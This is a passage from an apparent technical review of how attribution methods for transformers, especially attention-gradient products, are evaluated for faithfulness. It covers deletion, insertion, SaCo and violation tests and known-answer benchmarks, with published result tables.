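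Wu and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on three image transformers (ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). Their ablation tested attention with and without gradients, in the last layer and across all layers. These are the SaCo scores on ImageNet, averaged over the three models:

| | Last layer only | Across all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.25 |
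| Attention with gradients | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Multiplying attention by gradients roughly doubled the score in both columns, while combining layers added much less. The two versions that use all layers are Attention Rollout and Generic Attention Explainability, and the latter scored highest of the ten methods. Transformer Attribution scored 0.39 and AttCAT 0.36.

Methods that use gradients in other ways scored much lower, with 0.16 for Integrated Gradients and 0.11 for Grad-CAM. The gap doesn't prove that attention improves a gradient, because Integrated Gradients differentiates with respect to pixels and Grad-CAM averages gradients before using them. Wu and colleagues never scored a map made only from attention gradients, which might also have reached 0.46.

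More concentrated scores may also explain part of the gain from gradients. Products tend to exaggerate the differences between patches. If the most important group is usually ranked first, this would raise the SaCo score even without any improvement in ranking. Also reporting a plain rank correlation between group scores and removal effects would separate the two explanations.

The lead of Generic Attention Explainability also depended on the number of groups. It had the highest score in all three settings, but its advantage over AttCAT almost disappeared with smaller groups:

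| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| AttCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |

CP-LRP did no better here than random scores would, despite its earlier success on text and molecules. In tests by Achtibat and colleagues, it did well on photographs only with an extra rule to suppress noise. The version in this comparison may have lacked that rule.

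### Random maps and scattered pixels

Wu and colleagues also tested random attribution maps, which give every pixel a random score. These maps scored close to zero on SaCo for all three datasets. On older measures, which remove pixels cumulatively, they rivalled leading methods and sometimes beat Transformer Attribution and AttCAT. In one photograph of a bird, removing the first 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether Transformer Attribution, last-layer attention or chance determined the order of removal.

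The cause may be the location of the removed pixels. Scoring every pixel randomly spreads the deletions over the whole image, while attention-based methods score patches and remove connected regions. Scattered deletions can degrade an image quickly even when none of the removed pixels is particularly important.

The results for Integrated Gradients, which also scores single pixels, fit this explanation. It was the best method on three measures that removed the highest-scored pixels first, but the worst on one that removed the lowest-scored pixels first. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) reports a similar pattern for ResNet50, a convolutional network, where Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score (0.065) and the worst insertion score (0.154) of 11 existing methods.

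A fair random baseline should therefore remove pieces of the same size as the method under test. Chefer and colleagues included no random baseline in their comparisons, so their results do not show how much of the improvement from 20.05 to 17.32 a random ranking of patches could have matched. Random scores do not always do well. They came last on deletion in Angelakis's study of medical images.

### The fill value

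Removing part of a picture means replacing it with something else. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 replacements, including black, the mean colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and local averages. The deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50 changed a great deal depending on the replacement. The same instability appeared in an image transformer.

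Even in a linear model, which attribution method ranks the inputs correctly depends on how the test changes them. Take $y=3x_1+x_2$, with inputs of 0.1 and 2. Setting the first input to zero changes the output by 0.3, and setting the second to zero changes it by 2, so gradient times input gives the right order. If the test instead adds noise that averages 0.5, the output changes by 1.5 on average for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so the plain gradient gives the right order. Picard and colleagues proved that, for linear models in general, gradient times input is among the best methods when the test sets inputs to zero, and the plain gradient is optimal when it adds noise.

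A tester could therefore make multiplication look useful or useless just by choosing the fill. The fill's effect on attention-gradient products is harder to predict, because a black or grey patch doesn't set any attention links to zero, and the model still attends to the patch and reads a vector from it.

Standard fills also carry information. Picard and colleagues found that, for most of them, the model still confidently predicted a class when the fill covered the whole image. A generative model can paint in a realistic replacement instead, but it may restore what the test was meant to remove. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, for example, the generative model may replace the deleted snow with more snow.

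Insertion rankings changed much less with the fill, but that doesn't necessarily make insertion a good test. Early in an insertion test, the image is mostly fill with a few fragments showing. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual such images were by the distance between the model's internal representation of each image and that of the nearest training example. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images closer to it. Insertion may therefore mainly measure how quickly a few fragments make the model's representation of the image resemble those of training images.

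Their solution is to generate a fill for each model by optimising an image until the input to the model's last layer is zero. This fill removed more information than the standard fills while keeping the images closer to the training data. It improves the trade-off without eliminating it, and a fill made for one model may not be neutral for another.

### High scores through other internal pathways

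Even when a test measures the output reliably, the model might recognise a partly masked picture from features that played no role in its original prediction. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated this with a method that optimises a map directly for insertion. On ResNet50, these maps reached an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method.

They then identified the internal channels that supported the original prediction by removing channels until the predicted class's probability had halved, and repeated the insertion test without those channels. On ResNet50, the optimised maps kept 82% of their insertion score, so most of that score came from other channels. The existing methods they compared kept between 38% and 46%. The same optimisation could also make networks predict a requested class from an entirely black image. On DeiT-Small, an image transformer, it succeeded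 for 99.5% of the classes they requested.

They also compared several transformer methods on DeiT-Small. The last column gives the share of the insertion score that remained after they masked the patches that had supported the original prediction, so a lower share indicates a closer connection to that evidence.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Share that survived |
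|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 0.488 | 0.171 | 0.364 |
| AttnLRP | 0.518 | 0.061 | 0.467 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.844 | 0.184 | 0.453 |
| Optimised, with internal activations constrained | 0.609 | 0.165 | 0.397 |

Transformer Attribution ranked last of the four on insertion, with the lowest score, but depended most on the original evidence. AttnLRP had by far the best deletion score, though scattered damage from its pixel-level maps may have improved it.

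The patch test is inconclusive because it gave AttnLRP a higher share than the maps that deliberately exploited insertion, and Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that it doesn't separate AttnLRP from those maps. Removing channels or patches can also put the model in unnatural internal states. Attention-gradient products don't optimise insertion, so nothing here suggests that they exploit it in the same way. The risk is greater for methods such as FocusViT, whose developers chose its starting layer using a faithfulness score.

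### Correcting for the number of words kept

Tests on language models have a related weakness. One recent pair of measures uses each word's attribution as a probability. The first keeps each word with that probability and otherwise sets its vector to zero, so a word with a score of 0.9 stays nine times out of ten. It measures how little the model's next-word probabilities change. The second makes important words more likely to be removed and measures how much those probabilities change.

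Huang and Chan noticed that this favors methods with high average scores. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and Grad-ELLM, their own attention-gradient method, kept 62, while most other methods kept about 20. On the measure that keeps important words, Grad-ELLM got 0.138, random scores got 0.132, and every other method got less than 0.09, so random scores would rank second if these figures were taken at face value.

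Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 keep 1.4 words on average. Squaring them to 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01 lowers that average to about one word without changing their order. They repeated the tests for shares from 5% to 95% and measured the area under the resulting curve.

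On the corrected measures, Grad-ELLM's advantage was much less clear. It had the best average score of the nine methods when important words were removed, on both Llama and Mistral, but it did worse than last-layer attention and the plain gradient on both models when important words were kept.

Removal scores also vary widely between datasets, which the average doesn't show. For one of the two models, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.919, compared with 0.878 for the gradient and 0.768 for attention. Its lead over attention came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where scores ran from about 1.6 to 2.4, while scores on the other four datasets were all below 1. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would average 0.55 and attention 0.57. For the other model, random attributions did better than all eight real methods on the removal test for short film reviews.

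The main tests let the model recompute its attention after each change to the input. A product of attention and gradient leaves out this redistribution of attention, so the tests may disadvantage such methods. Huang and Chan propose a second version of the tests that holds attention fixed at its original values, which is closer to the removal that the product estimates.

### Faithfulness Correlation

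Some studies remove pixels in random sets rather than in ranked order. Faithfulness Correlation is the correlation between the total attribution in each set and the change in the output when that set is removed. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 13 attribution methods on eight image models, with 1,000 photographs, and found that it barely separated the methods.

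Their settings may partly explain this result, and they limit their conclusion to those settings. Each removal changed 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, and they made only 20 removals per image. They also took the absolute value of every attribution first, which treats evidence against a class as evidence for it and could lower the correlation for methods whose signs were right.

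The benchmark included Attention Rollout and AttnLRP but no attention-gradient product. When it compared architectures on a localization test, the rankings of methods on different models had an average correlation of only 0.35, so a method that wins on ViT-Base and similar models may not win on other kinds of transformers.

### Multiplying gradients by learned features

Products can also use something other than attention. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026), a TU Wien thesis, uses sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a texture or an object.

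For every image patch, the method multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature. A feature contributes strongly only if it is present in the patch and affects the prediction. The method combines these products into one number per patch, which it uses to strengthen or weaken attention before Generic Attention Explainability joins the layers. The final map therefore contains products from both features and attention.

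Šula tested the method on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and everyday photographs, with two types of image transformer. These are the gains over unmodified Generic Attention Explainability:

| Measure | Improvement |
|---|---|
| SaCo | 10.5% to 34.8% |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 9.7% to 43.0% |
| Pixel flipping (a deletion test) | 1.8% to 10.8% |

No measure got worse on any dataset. The improvements were statistically significant on all three measures for one dataset and on two of three for each of the others. The gains are relative, so a large percentage may reflect a low starting score. The deletion test, which depends only on the ranking, improved the least. The method also requires a trained sparse autoencoder for the model being studied, which makes it less convenient than a product that needs one forward and one backward pass.

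The thesis also tested the feature activations and their gradients separately, and neither alone produced the improvement. This is direct evidence for multiplying a signal by its gradient, though the signal here is a learned feature, not an attention weight.

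## Whether the gain comes from size, sign or class

Multiplying attention by its gradient adds information from the gradient's size, sign and dependence on the class all at once. In the ablation by Wu and colleagues, the three together roughly doubled attention's SaCo score, so we can't tell from that result which of them helped.

### The violation test

Deletion tests use only the order of the scores. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked the sign. For each input, they took the part $x^*$ with the largest score, ignoring its sign, and removed it. They then measured $\Delta C$, the fall in the model's confidence in its predicted class. If $w(x^*)$ is the score, the attribution fails when

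$$w(x^*)\,\Delta C<0$$

Suppose an attribution for the restaurant review gives "good" the largest score, 0.5. Deleting the word raises the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.95, so $\Delta C$ is −0.05 and the attribution fails, though it would have passed with a score of −0.5.

Liu and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on nine datasets covering sentiment, news topics, paraphrases, inference between sentences, and questions about texts and pictures. Their text models had either an LSTM or a convolutional encoder, followed by one of two kinds of attention. For questions about pictures they used four models, two of them transformers (VisualBERT and LXMERT). They removed parts of the input in three ways, by deleting them, setting their attention to zero, or replacing them with a neutral token or a vector of zeros, and averaged the results.

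### Separating size from sign

On three of the datasets, they also multiplied attention by the gradient's size alone or its sign alone. The last three columns give the share of inputs that failed the test.

| Score | Top part chosen by | Label | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention | Always positive | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | Attention | Sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
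| Attention × size of gradient | Size of product | Always positive | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | Size of product | Sign of gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Multiplying attention by only the gradient's sign doesn't change the size of any score, so it picks the same top part as attention alone (unless a gradient is exactly zero). It still halved the failures on Yelp, a set of business reviews. All of that gain came from correctly labelling the same words as evidence for or against the prediction.

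The size-only version can't label any part as negative, so it gains by choosing a different part, one that more often supports the prediction. This is probably because the part with the most attention sometimes has almost no effect, and the direction of that effect is then close to random. Parts with large effects mostly support the predicted class.

Size and sign therefore contributed about equally on Yelp and on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures, while size contributed more on the AG News articles. Neither alone produced the full gain. On VQA 2.0, using both lowered the failure rate by 0.34, more than the sum of their separate reductions, 0.15 and 0.13.

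The test checks only one part of each input, and it counts a removal that changes the confidence by 0.0001 as much as one that changes it by 0.5. A method can also do well without identifying opposing evidence, as long as it ranks supporting evidence first. Generic Attention Explainability, for example, gives no negative scores, yet it had the lowest failure rate of any method on the transformers.

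Ranking tests can miss sign errors. Liu and colleagues found that inputs with high and low failure rates scored almost the same on four existing measures of faithfulness. Cui and colleagues explain how this can happen in images. A rectified product may wrongly give positive scores to the background or to an object from another class, but a test that removes the highest-scored patches first won't detect the error if the target object scores higher still.

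### Signs in deeper models

When Liu and colleagues added non-linear layers to their text models, almost every method failed more often. A gradient describes the effect of a small change to a part, and each extra layer creates more opportunity for the output to change direction before the whole part is removed.

Their averages for all models and datasets show a larger problem in transformers. The deletion score in the table is the area under the performance curve as the highest-scored parts are removed. Lower is better in every column.

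| Method | Failures, simpler models | Deletion, simpler models | Failures, transformers | Deletion, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.570 | 0.468 | 0.581 |
| Attention | 0.309 | 0.422 | 0.454 | 0.477 |
| Attention × gradient, one layer | 0.069 | 0.352 | 0.287 | 0.538 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.095 | 0.345 | 0.419 | 0.551 |
| Transformer Attribution | – | – | 0.265 | 0.458 |
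| Generic Attention Explainability | – | – | 0.212 | 0.451 |

In the simpler models, the product beat attention on both measures. In the transformers, the product from the last layer labelled direction better than attention but ranked the parts worse, with a deletion score not far from random. Generic Attention Explainability beat attention on both measures. It rectifies the products and also uses every layer, so the comparison doesn't show which change improved the ranking. It still failed the sign test on 21% of inputs. The transformers answered only questions about pictures, so some of the difference between the two groups of models may come from the task.

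In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) tested BiCAM, a method for image transformers that keeps the signs. It multiplies the class token's slightly smoothed attention by the gradient and sums the products over the last two-thirds of the layers without rectification. They compared it on ImageNet with AGCAM, which also combines attention with class gradients. BiCAM did better when they removed the lowest-scored patches first (0.548 against 0.530, where higher is better) and slightly worse when they removed the highest-scored first (0.165 against 0.161, where lower is better).

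That agrees with Cui and colleagues, who added a zebra to photographs and found that signs mainly helped to find opposing evidence. But on VOC photographs containing two classes of object, most of BiCAM's advantage appeared when the highest-scored patches were removed first (0.469 against 0.501). Su and Luo did not test a rectified version of BiCAM, and the two methods differ in other ways, so the signs may not be responsible for either result.

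### A breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tried to remove the class information from products of attention and gradients. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts from the ODELIA challenge, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained on 792 scans and kept 116 for testing. In their model, an image transformer extracts features from each two-dimensional slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines the slices into one prediction.

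Poolpol and colleagues compared seven methods: last-layer attention, Attention Rollout, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout, GMAR, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of by an average gradient. The two attention methods produce a separate map for each slice, so they weighted each map by the second transformer's attention to that slice.

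They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value: black, white, or the lowest intensity in that scan. The black and white values lay far outside the range of real scans. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the model from attending to the patch at all. These are the deletion scores for class-specific maps, where lower is better:

| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
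|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM took the top two places with every removal method, never more than 0.010 apart and with overlapping confidence intervals. The gap between the methods and a random order changed most, growing for Gradient Attention Rollout from 0.009 with black patches to 0.176 with attention masking. Black patches probably disrupt the model so much that the order of removal hardly matters.

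Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, found a clearer reversal in tests of four networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. When they set removed pixels to zero, Attention Rollout on an image transformer had a much better (lower) deletion score (0.211) than Grad-CAM on the other three networks (0.432 to 0.525). When they blurred the pixels instead, the order reversed. Because the two methods ran on different networks, the reversal applies to pairs of model and method rather than to the methods alone.

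For the class comparison, Poolpol and colleagues used attention masking. They made the gradient methods class-agnostic by averaging the maps for all three classes. These versions also used absolute gradients instead of rectified ones. Higher insertion scores are better.

| Method | Deletion, class-specific | Deletion, class-agnostic | Insertion, class-specific | Insertion, class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
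| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Attention Rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |

With class information, Gradient Attention Rollout beat Attention Rollout by 0.077 on deletion. Without it, the lead shrank to 0.004, and last-layer attention did slightly better than both. On insertion, the class-agnostic version fell below both attention methods, although the confidence intervals overlap. (GMAR's deletion score is less certain, because the study also gives it as 0.412 for the same test.)

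### Whether the loss comes from class or sign

Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from class information rather than from how they build their maps. The results for Gradient Attention Rollout are consistent with this, but its class-agnostic version also lost the signs of the gradients. With absolute gradients, a patch that counts strongly against "malignant" gets a high score for that class instead of zero.

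Sign and class also overlap mathematically. In a two-class model, the probabilities add up to one, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. Their gradients therefore have equal sizes and opposite signs, and are identical once the signs are removed.

With more classes, the gradients of all the probabilities with respect to one attention weight still add up to zero. If they are 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4, for example, the positive gradients add up to 0.6 and the absolute values to 1.2. The first sum is always half the second, so averaging rectified gradients over every class removes the signs and ranks the links exactly as averaging absolute gradients does. This holds exactly for the gradients of probabilities in a single layer, but not for raw class scores or for maps that multiply layers together.

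In the example images from Cui and colleagues, taking absolute gradients for a single chosen class was enough to make the maps highlight every object. Dropping the signs might therefore explain much of the loss in the MRI study, even without averaging over classes. A version with absolute gradients for one class would test this, but Poolpol and colleagues did not include one.

The results for the other methods suggest that class information isn't enough for a good score. Grad-SAM uses the gradient of the same class as Gradient Attention Rollout, but it did no better than plain attention on deletion, and losing the class information slightly improved its scores. The way Gradient Attention Rollout combines heads and layers must matter too. Grad-CAM fell the most, from joint first almost to the random score of 0.512. It adds up many channels, some with negative weights that cancel others, so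 taking absolute values may have damaged its maps for reasons unrelated to class.

The model was only 57% accurate. It separated malignant scans from the rest fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 (0.5 would be chance), but the area was only 0.69 for each of the other two classes. Poolpol and colleagues rightly reply that an attribution should be faithful to a weak model as well as to a strong one. But the value of class information may depend on how well a model distinguishes its classes, so the size of the loss may be different in a better model.

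### Whether class information is an unfair advantage

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give a reason to distrust high scores from class-specific methods. They proved that an attribution for the true label can select features that predict the label better than the full input does, because it leaves out evidence for other classes. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital based on the full discharge note, but omitting "denies" from "denies chest pain" could raise that estimate to 80%. They found signs of this effect in heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes.

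Explaining the predicted class avoids part of the problem. The prediction depends only on the input, so on average the attribution can't add information about the true label beyond what the input already contains. The attribution can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is, and an insertion test that tracks confidence in that class may give it a higher score as a result.

In one large comparison, most of the gain from multiplying attention by gradients remained without the true label. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) reports deletion tests on a ViT-B/16 image transformer, where lower scores are better. Attention Rollout, which doesn't use gradients, scored 23.0. Generic Attention Explainability, which multiplies attention by gradients, scored 18.7 when it explained the predicted class and 17.7 when it explained the true one.

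Class information is also useful in an attribution. A doctor who asks why the model chose "malignant" needs to know what raised the score for "malignant", and attention can't distinguish that from what raised the score for "benign". Jethani and colleagues accept that class-specific attributions help with such questions, and give the example of a chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing.

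Making the methods class-agnostic is therefore fair when comparing them as general maps of what the model used. But the results of that comparison are not a good reason to discount the product of attention and gradients as an explanation of one decision, because such an explanation should depend on the class. The gradient already has this class information before it is multiplied by attention, so the MRI results don't show whether the multiplication is necessary.

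### What attention adds to the gradient

Barkan and colleagues came closest to answering this when they tested Grad-SAM against simpler versions of itself on BERT. They masked the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured the average fall in accuracy, so higher is better:

| Score | Film review sentences | News topics | Full film reviews | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.113 | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.093 |
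| Signed gradient | 0.072 | 0.109 | 0.031 | 0.113 |
| Rectified gradient | 0.179 | 0.132 | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| Attention × signed gradient | 0.152 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 0.103 |
| Attention × rectified gradient | 0.195 | 0.140 | 0.065 | 0.122 |

The rectified product performed best of these versions on all four datasets, but the rectified gradient alone achieved 64% to 93% of the product's gain over attention. Multiplying the rectified gradient by attention added between 0.002 and 0.016, and Barkan and colleagues give no margins of error. Attention helped consistently here, but much less than comparing the product with attention alone would suggest.

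The signed versions did worse than the rectified ones, which seems to conflict with the violation test, where signs helped. The text models in that test had a single attention layer with one weight per word, whereas Grad-SAM sums over 144 heads. In that sum, the many small negative values can cancel the few large positive ones, so a sign may be informative for a single weight and still make the summed attribution worse.

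In image transformers, gradients may give more faithful attributions when they are not multiplied by attention. Bousselham and colleagues' method, LeGrad, sets negative attention gradients to zero and averages the result over heads, tokens and layers, without using attention weights. It beat Generic Attention Explainability on all five models they tested, whether they removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked parts of the image first. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 15.1 against 18.7 on ViT-B/16 and 21.3 against 29.2 on the largest model, which has about 2.5 billion parameters.

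Bousselham and colleagues blame the attention weights, which often concentrate on a few background patches regardless of the question. They add that these patches have very small gradients, but a small gradient should also shrink the product, so their explanation can't be complete. LeGrad also averages the layers instead of multiplying them and computes a separate class score from each layer's own vectors, and either change could account for its lead.

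### The missing experiment

A full factorial design would test every combination of the factors while keeping everything else the same. With $A$ for the attention weight and $G$ for its gradient, the scores for a link would be:

| | No gradient | Size only | Sign only | Signed | Rectified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | Constant | $\lvert G\rvert$ | $\text{sign}(G)$ | $G$ | $\max(0,G)$ |
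| With attention | $A$ | $A\lvert G\rvert$ | $A\,\text{sign}(G)$ | $AG$ | $A\max(0,G)$ |

Liu and colleagues tested the first four scores in the lower row, and Barkan and colleagues tested five of the ten. None of the ablations here includes the size of the gradient without attention, so they can't separate the effect of attention from that of gradient size.

Other studies change several factors at once. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, ran the same pipeline with and without gradients on photographs of Mexican buildings. Adding gradients improved the deletion score from 0.323 to 0.282 and the insertion score from 0.867 to 0.878. The gradient probably caused the improvement, because the rest of the pipeline stayed the same, but it introduced size, sign and class together.

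To separate the effect of class from those of size and sign, researchers could compute each gradient-based score for the predicted class, for another class chosen at random, and as an average over all classes. If maps for the random class did almost as well as maps for the predicted class, the gain would have little to do with class. Sign would matter little if absolute gradients for the predicted class did as well as rectified ones.

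Researchers would also have to repeat the whole design for each way of combining layers, because multiplying layers could put the signed scores at a disadvantage that adding layers would not. Jia and colleagues used a small factorial design for a related question, crossing how directly a method reads attention with how many layers it covers.

Each version should go through the same deletion, insertion and violation tests, with the same kind of removal. The attributions would take little computation, because all ten scores can come from the same stored attention weights and gradients. Most of the computation would go into rerunning the model for each removal.

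## Tests with a known right answer

Removal tests estimate which parts of an input mattered by measuring how the model's output changes without them, which can be misleading. If either of two words in a text is enough to make a model answer "yes", removing one doesn't change the answer, so a deletion test penalises any attribution that ranks that word first.

In known-answer tests, researchers set the right answer in advance. Some insert shortcut words into text, render images with removable parts or arrange photographs in a grid. Others build a model that follows a known rule. Most of these benchmarks test methods that multiply the gradient by the input instead of by attention, so much of their evidence about attention-gradient products is indirect.

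### Shortcut words in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted invented words into short film reviews (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- A single word determines the label.
- A word determines the label only if another special word is also present.
- Two words appear together, and their order determines the label.

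They added these texts to the original training data, making each dataset 20% larger. They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts by testing them on texts in which only the shortcut predicted the label. The models got at least 99.7% of these right, while models trained without the shortcuts got 50%.

The main score is precision, the share of the shortcut's words that the attribution ranks at the top. For a two-word shortcut, an attribution that puts only one of them in its top two gets 0.5. These are the results for the short film reviews:

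| Score for each word | BERT, single word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Average of the gradient's components | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
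| Integrated Gradients, neutral token as baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

On BERT, multiplying the gradient by the input made the attributions much worse. Across all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, the length of the gradient scored 0.87 to 1.00, while the product scored 0.29 to 0.59. On the LSTM, the product did better in seven combinations, tied in one and did worse in one. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual paths make its gradients less noisy.

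That could explain why gradient length works well on BERT, but not why the product fails. A likely cause is LayerNorm, which BERT applies to each token's vector right after the embedding step. LayerNorm cancels any change in the vector's length, so if the researchers took the vectors before LayerNorm, the dot product of vector and gradient would be close to zero for every token, including the shortcut. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so the gradient's components would add up to zero. Averaging them did about as badly as the product, whereas neither effect forces the gradient's length to zero.

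The Integrated Gradients results also fit this explanation. With a baseline of zeros, the method had exactly the same precision as the product in all nine BERT combinations, but not on the LSTM. If LayerNorm cancels the vector's length, moving along the path from zero only rescales the gradient, so the ranking stays the same.

The failure on BERT may therefore come from where the researchers took the vectors, not from multiplication in general. LayerNorm doesn't cancel a change in a single attention weight in this way, so multiplying attention by its gradient wouldn't necessarily fail for the same reason, but Bastings and colleagues didn't test any attention-based method.

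A method that identifies one kind of shortcut may also miss another. On long film reviews, the product of attention and gradients had a precision of 1.00 on the LSTM when a single word determined the label, but only 0.35 when that word needed another beside it to determine the label.

### Forcing the model to use the cue

A model may ignore a planted cue if something else in the input predicts the label equally well. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier benchmark of dog and bird images, where the background always matched the animal. A model trained on those images was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone or both. An attribution that highlighted the animal could therefore have been right, although the benchmark's designers had assumed that a correct attribution would highlight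 only the background.

Zhou and colleagues solve this by reassigning the labels. With two classes, they keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant a cue that matches the new label. If $r$ is 0.5, the original content no longer predicts anything, and a model that is nearly always right must be using the cue. They then measure how much of the total attribution falls in the region $F$ that contains the cue, where $s_i$ is the score of part $i$:

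$$\text{Share}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|}$$

The region has to include every place where a cue could have appeared. If a watermark is at the top for one class and at the bottom for the other, a model can identify the second class from the empty space at the top.

One study tested attention on beer reviews, using an LSTM with one attention layer. It reassigned the labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. These articles were then the only reliable clue to the label, and the model was over 97% accurate, so almost all the attention should have fallen on them. Only 8.6% did, barely more than the articles' 7.9% share of the words. The articles' share of the attention averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs.

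In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half did not. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average and the useless ones about 12.6%. When the useful articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points between runs. Attention could therefore differ greatly between runs with the same design and accuracy.

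Some of this may be due to the LSTM, which mixes words before attention weights them, so attention to a neighbour of "the" may be reasonable. Multiplying attention by its gradient would not solve this, because the product would still apply to the same mixed vectors. Zhou and colleagues did not test this product.

They also trained 100 bird classifiers on photographs they had altered with blurring, noise, watermarks, or changes in colour or brightness. About 70 of the classifiers reached 95% accuracy. For these, neither the plain gradient nor Grad-CAM consistently put most of its attribution on the altered region. The best method, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, put an average of 69% of its attribution on the altered region when that region covered 40% of the image.

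### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a test can remove a part without showing the model an unfamiliar input, such as a bird with a grey square over the part.

The benchmark adds up the attribution within each part and counts the part as important if its share exceeds a threshold. These are some of the results for ViT-B/16. Higher is better in every column.

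| Method | Prediction survives with only the important parts | Prediction changes without them | Irrelevant parts left out | Ranking of parts | Right parts for the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 | – |
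| Transformer Attribution | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

The ranking column compares each part's attribution with the fall in the class score when that part is removed. A score of 0.5 means no correlation, and gradient times input scored close to that, so it ranked the parts almost at random. Transformer Attribution's 0.74 and Attention Rollout's 0.76 correspond to rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.52.

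Transformer Attribution found the important parts more reliably than Attention Rollout but ranked them no better. The small difference in ranking could easily be chance, since retraining the transformer changed the scores of gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test by 0.02 to 0.03.

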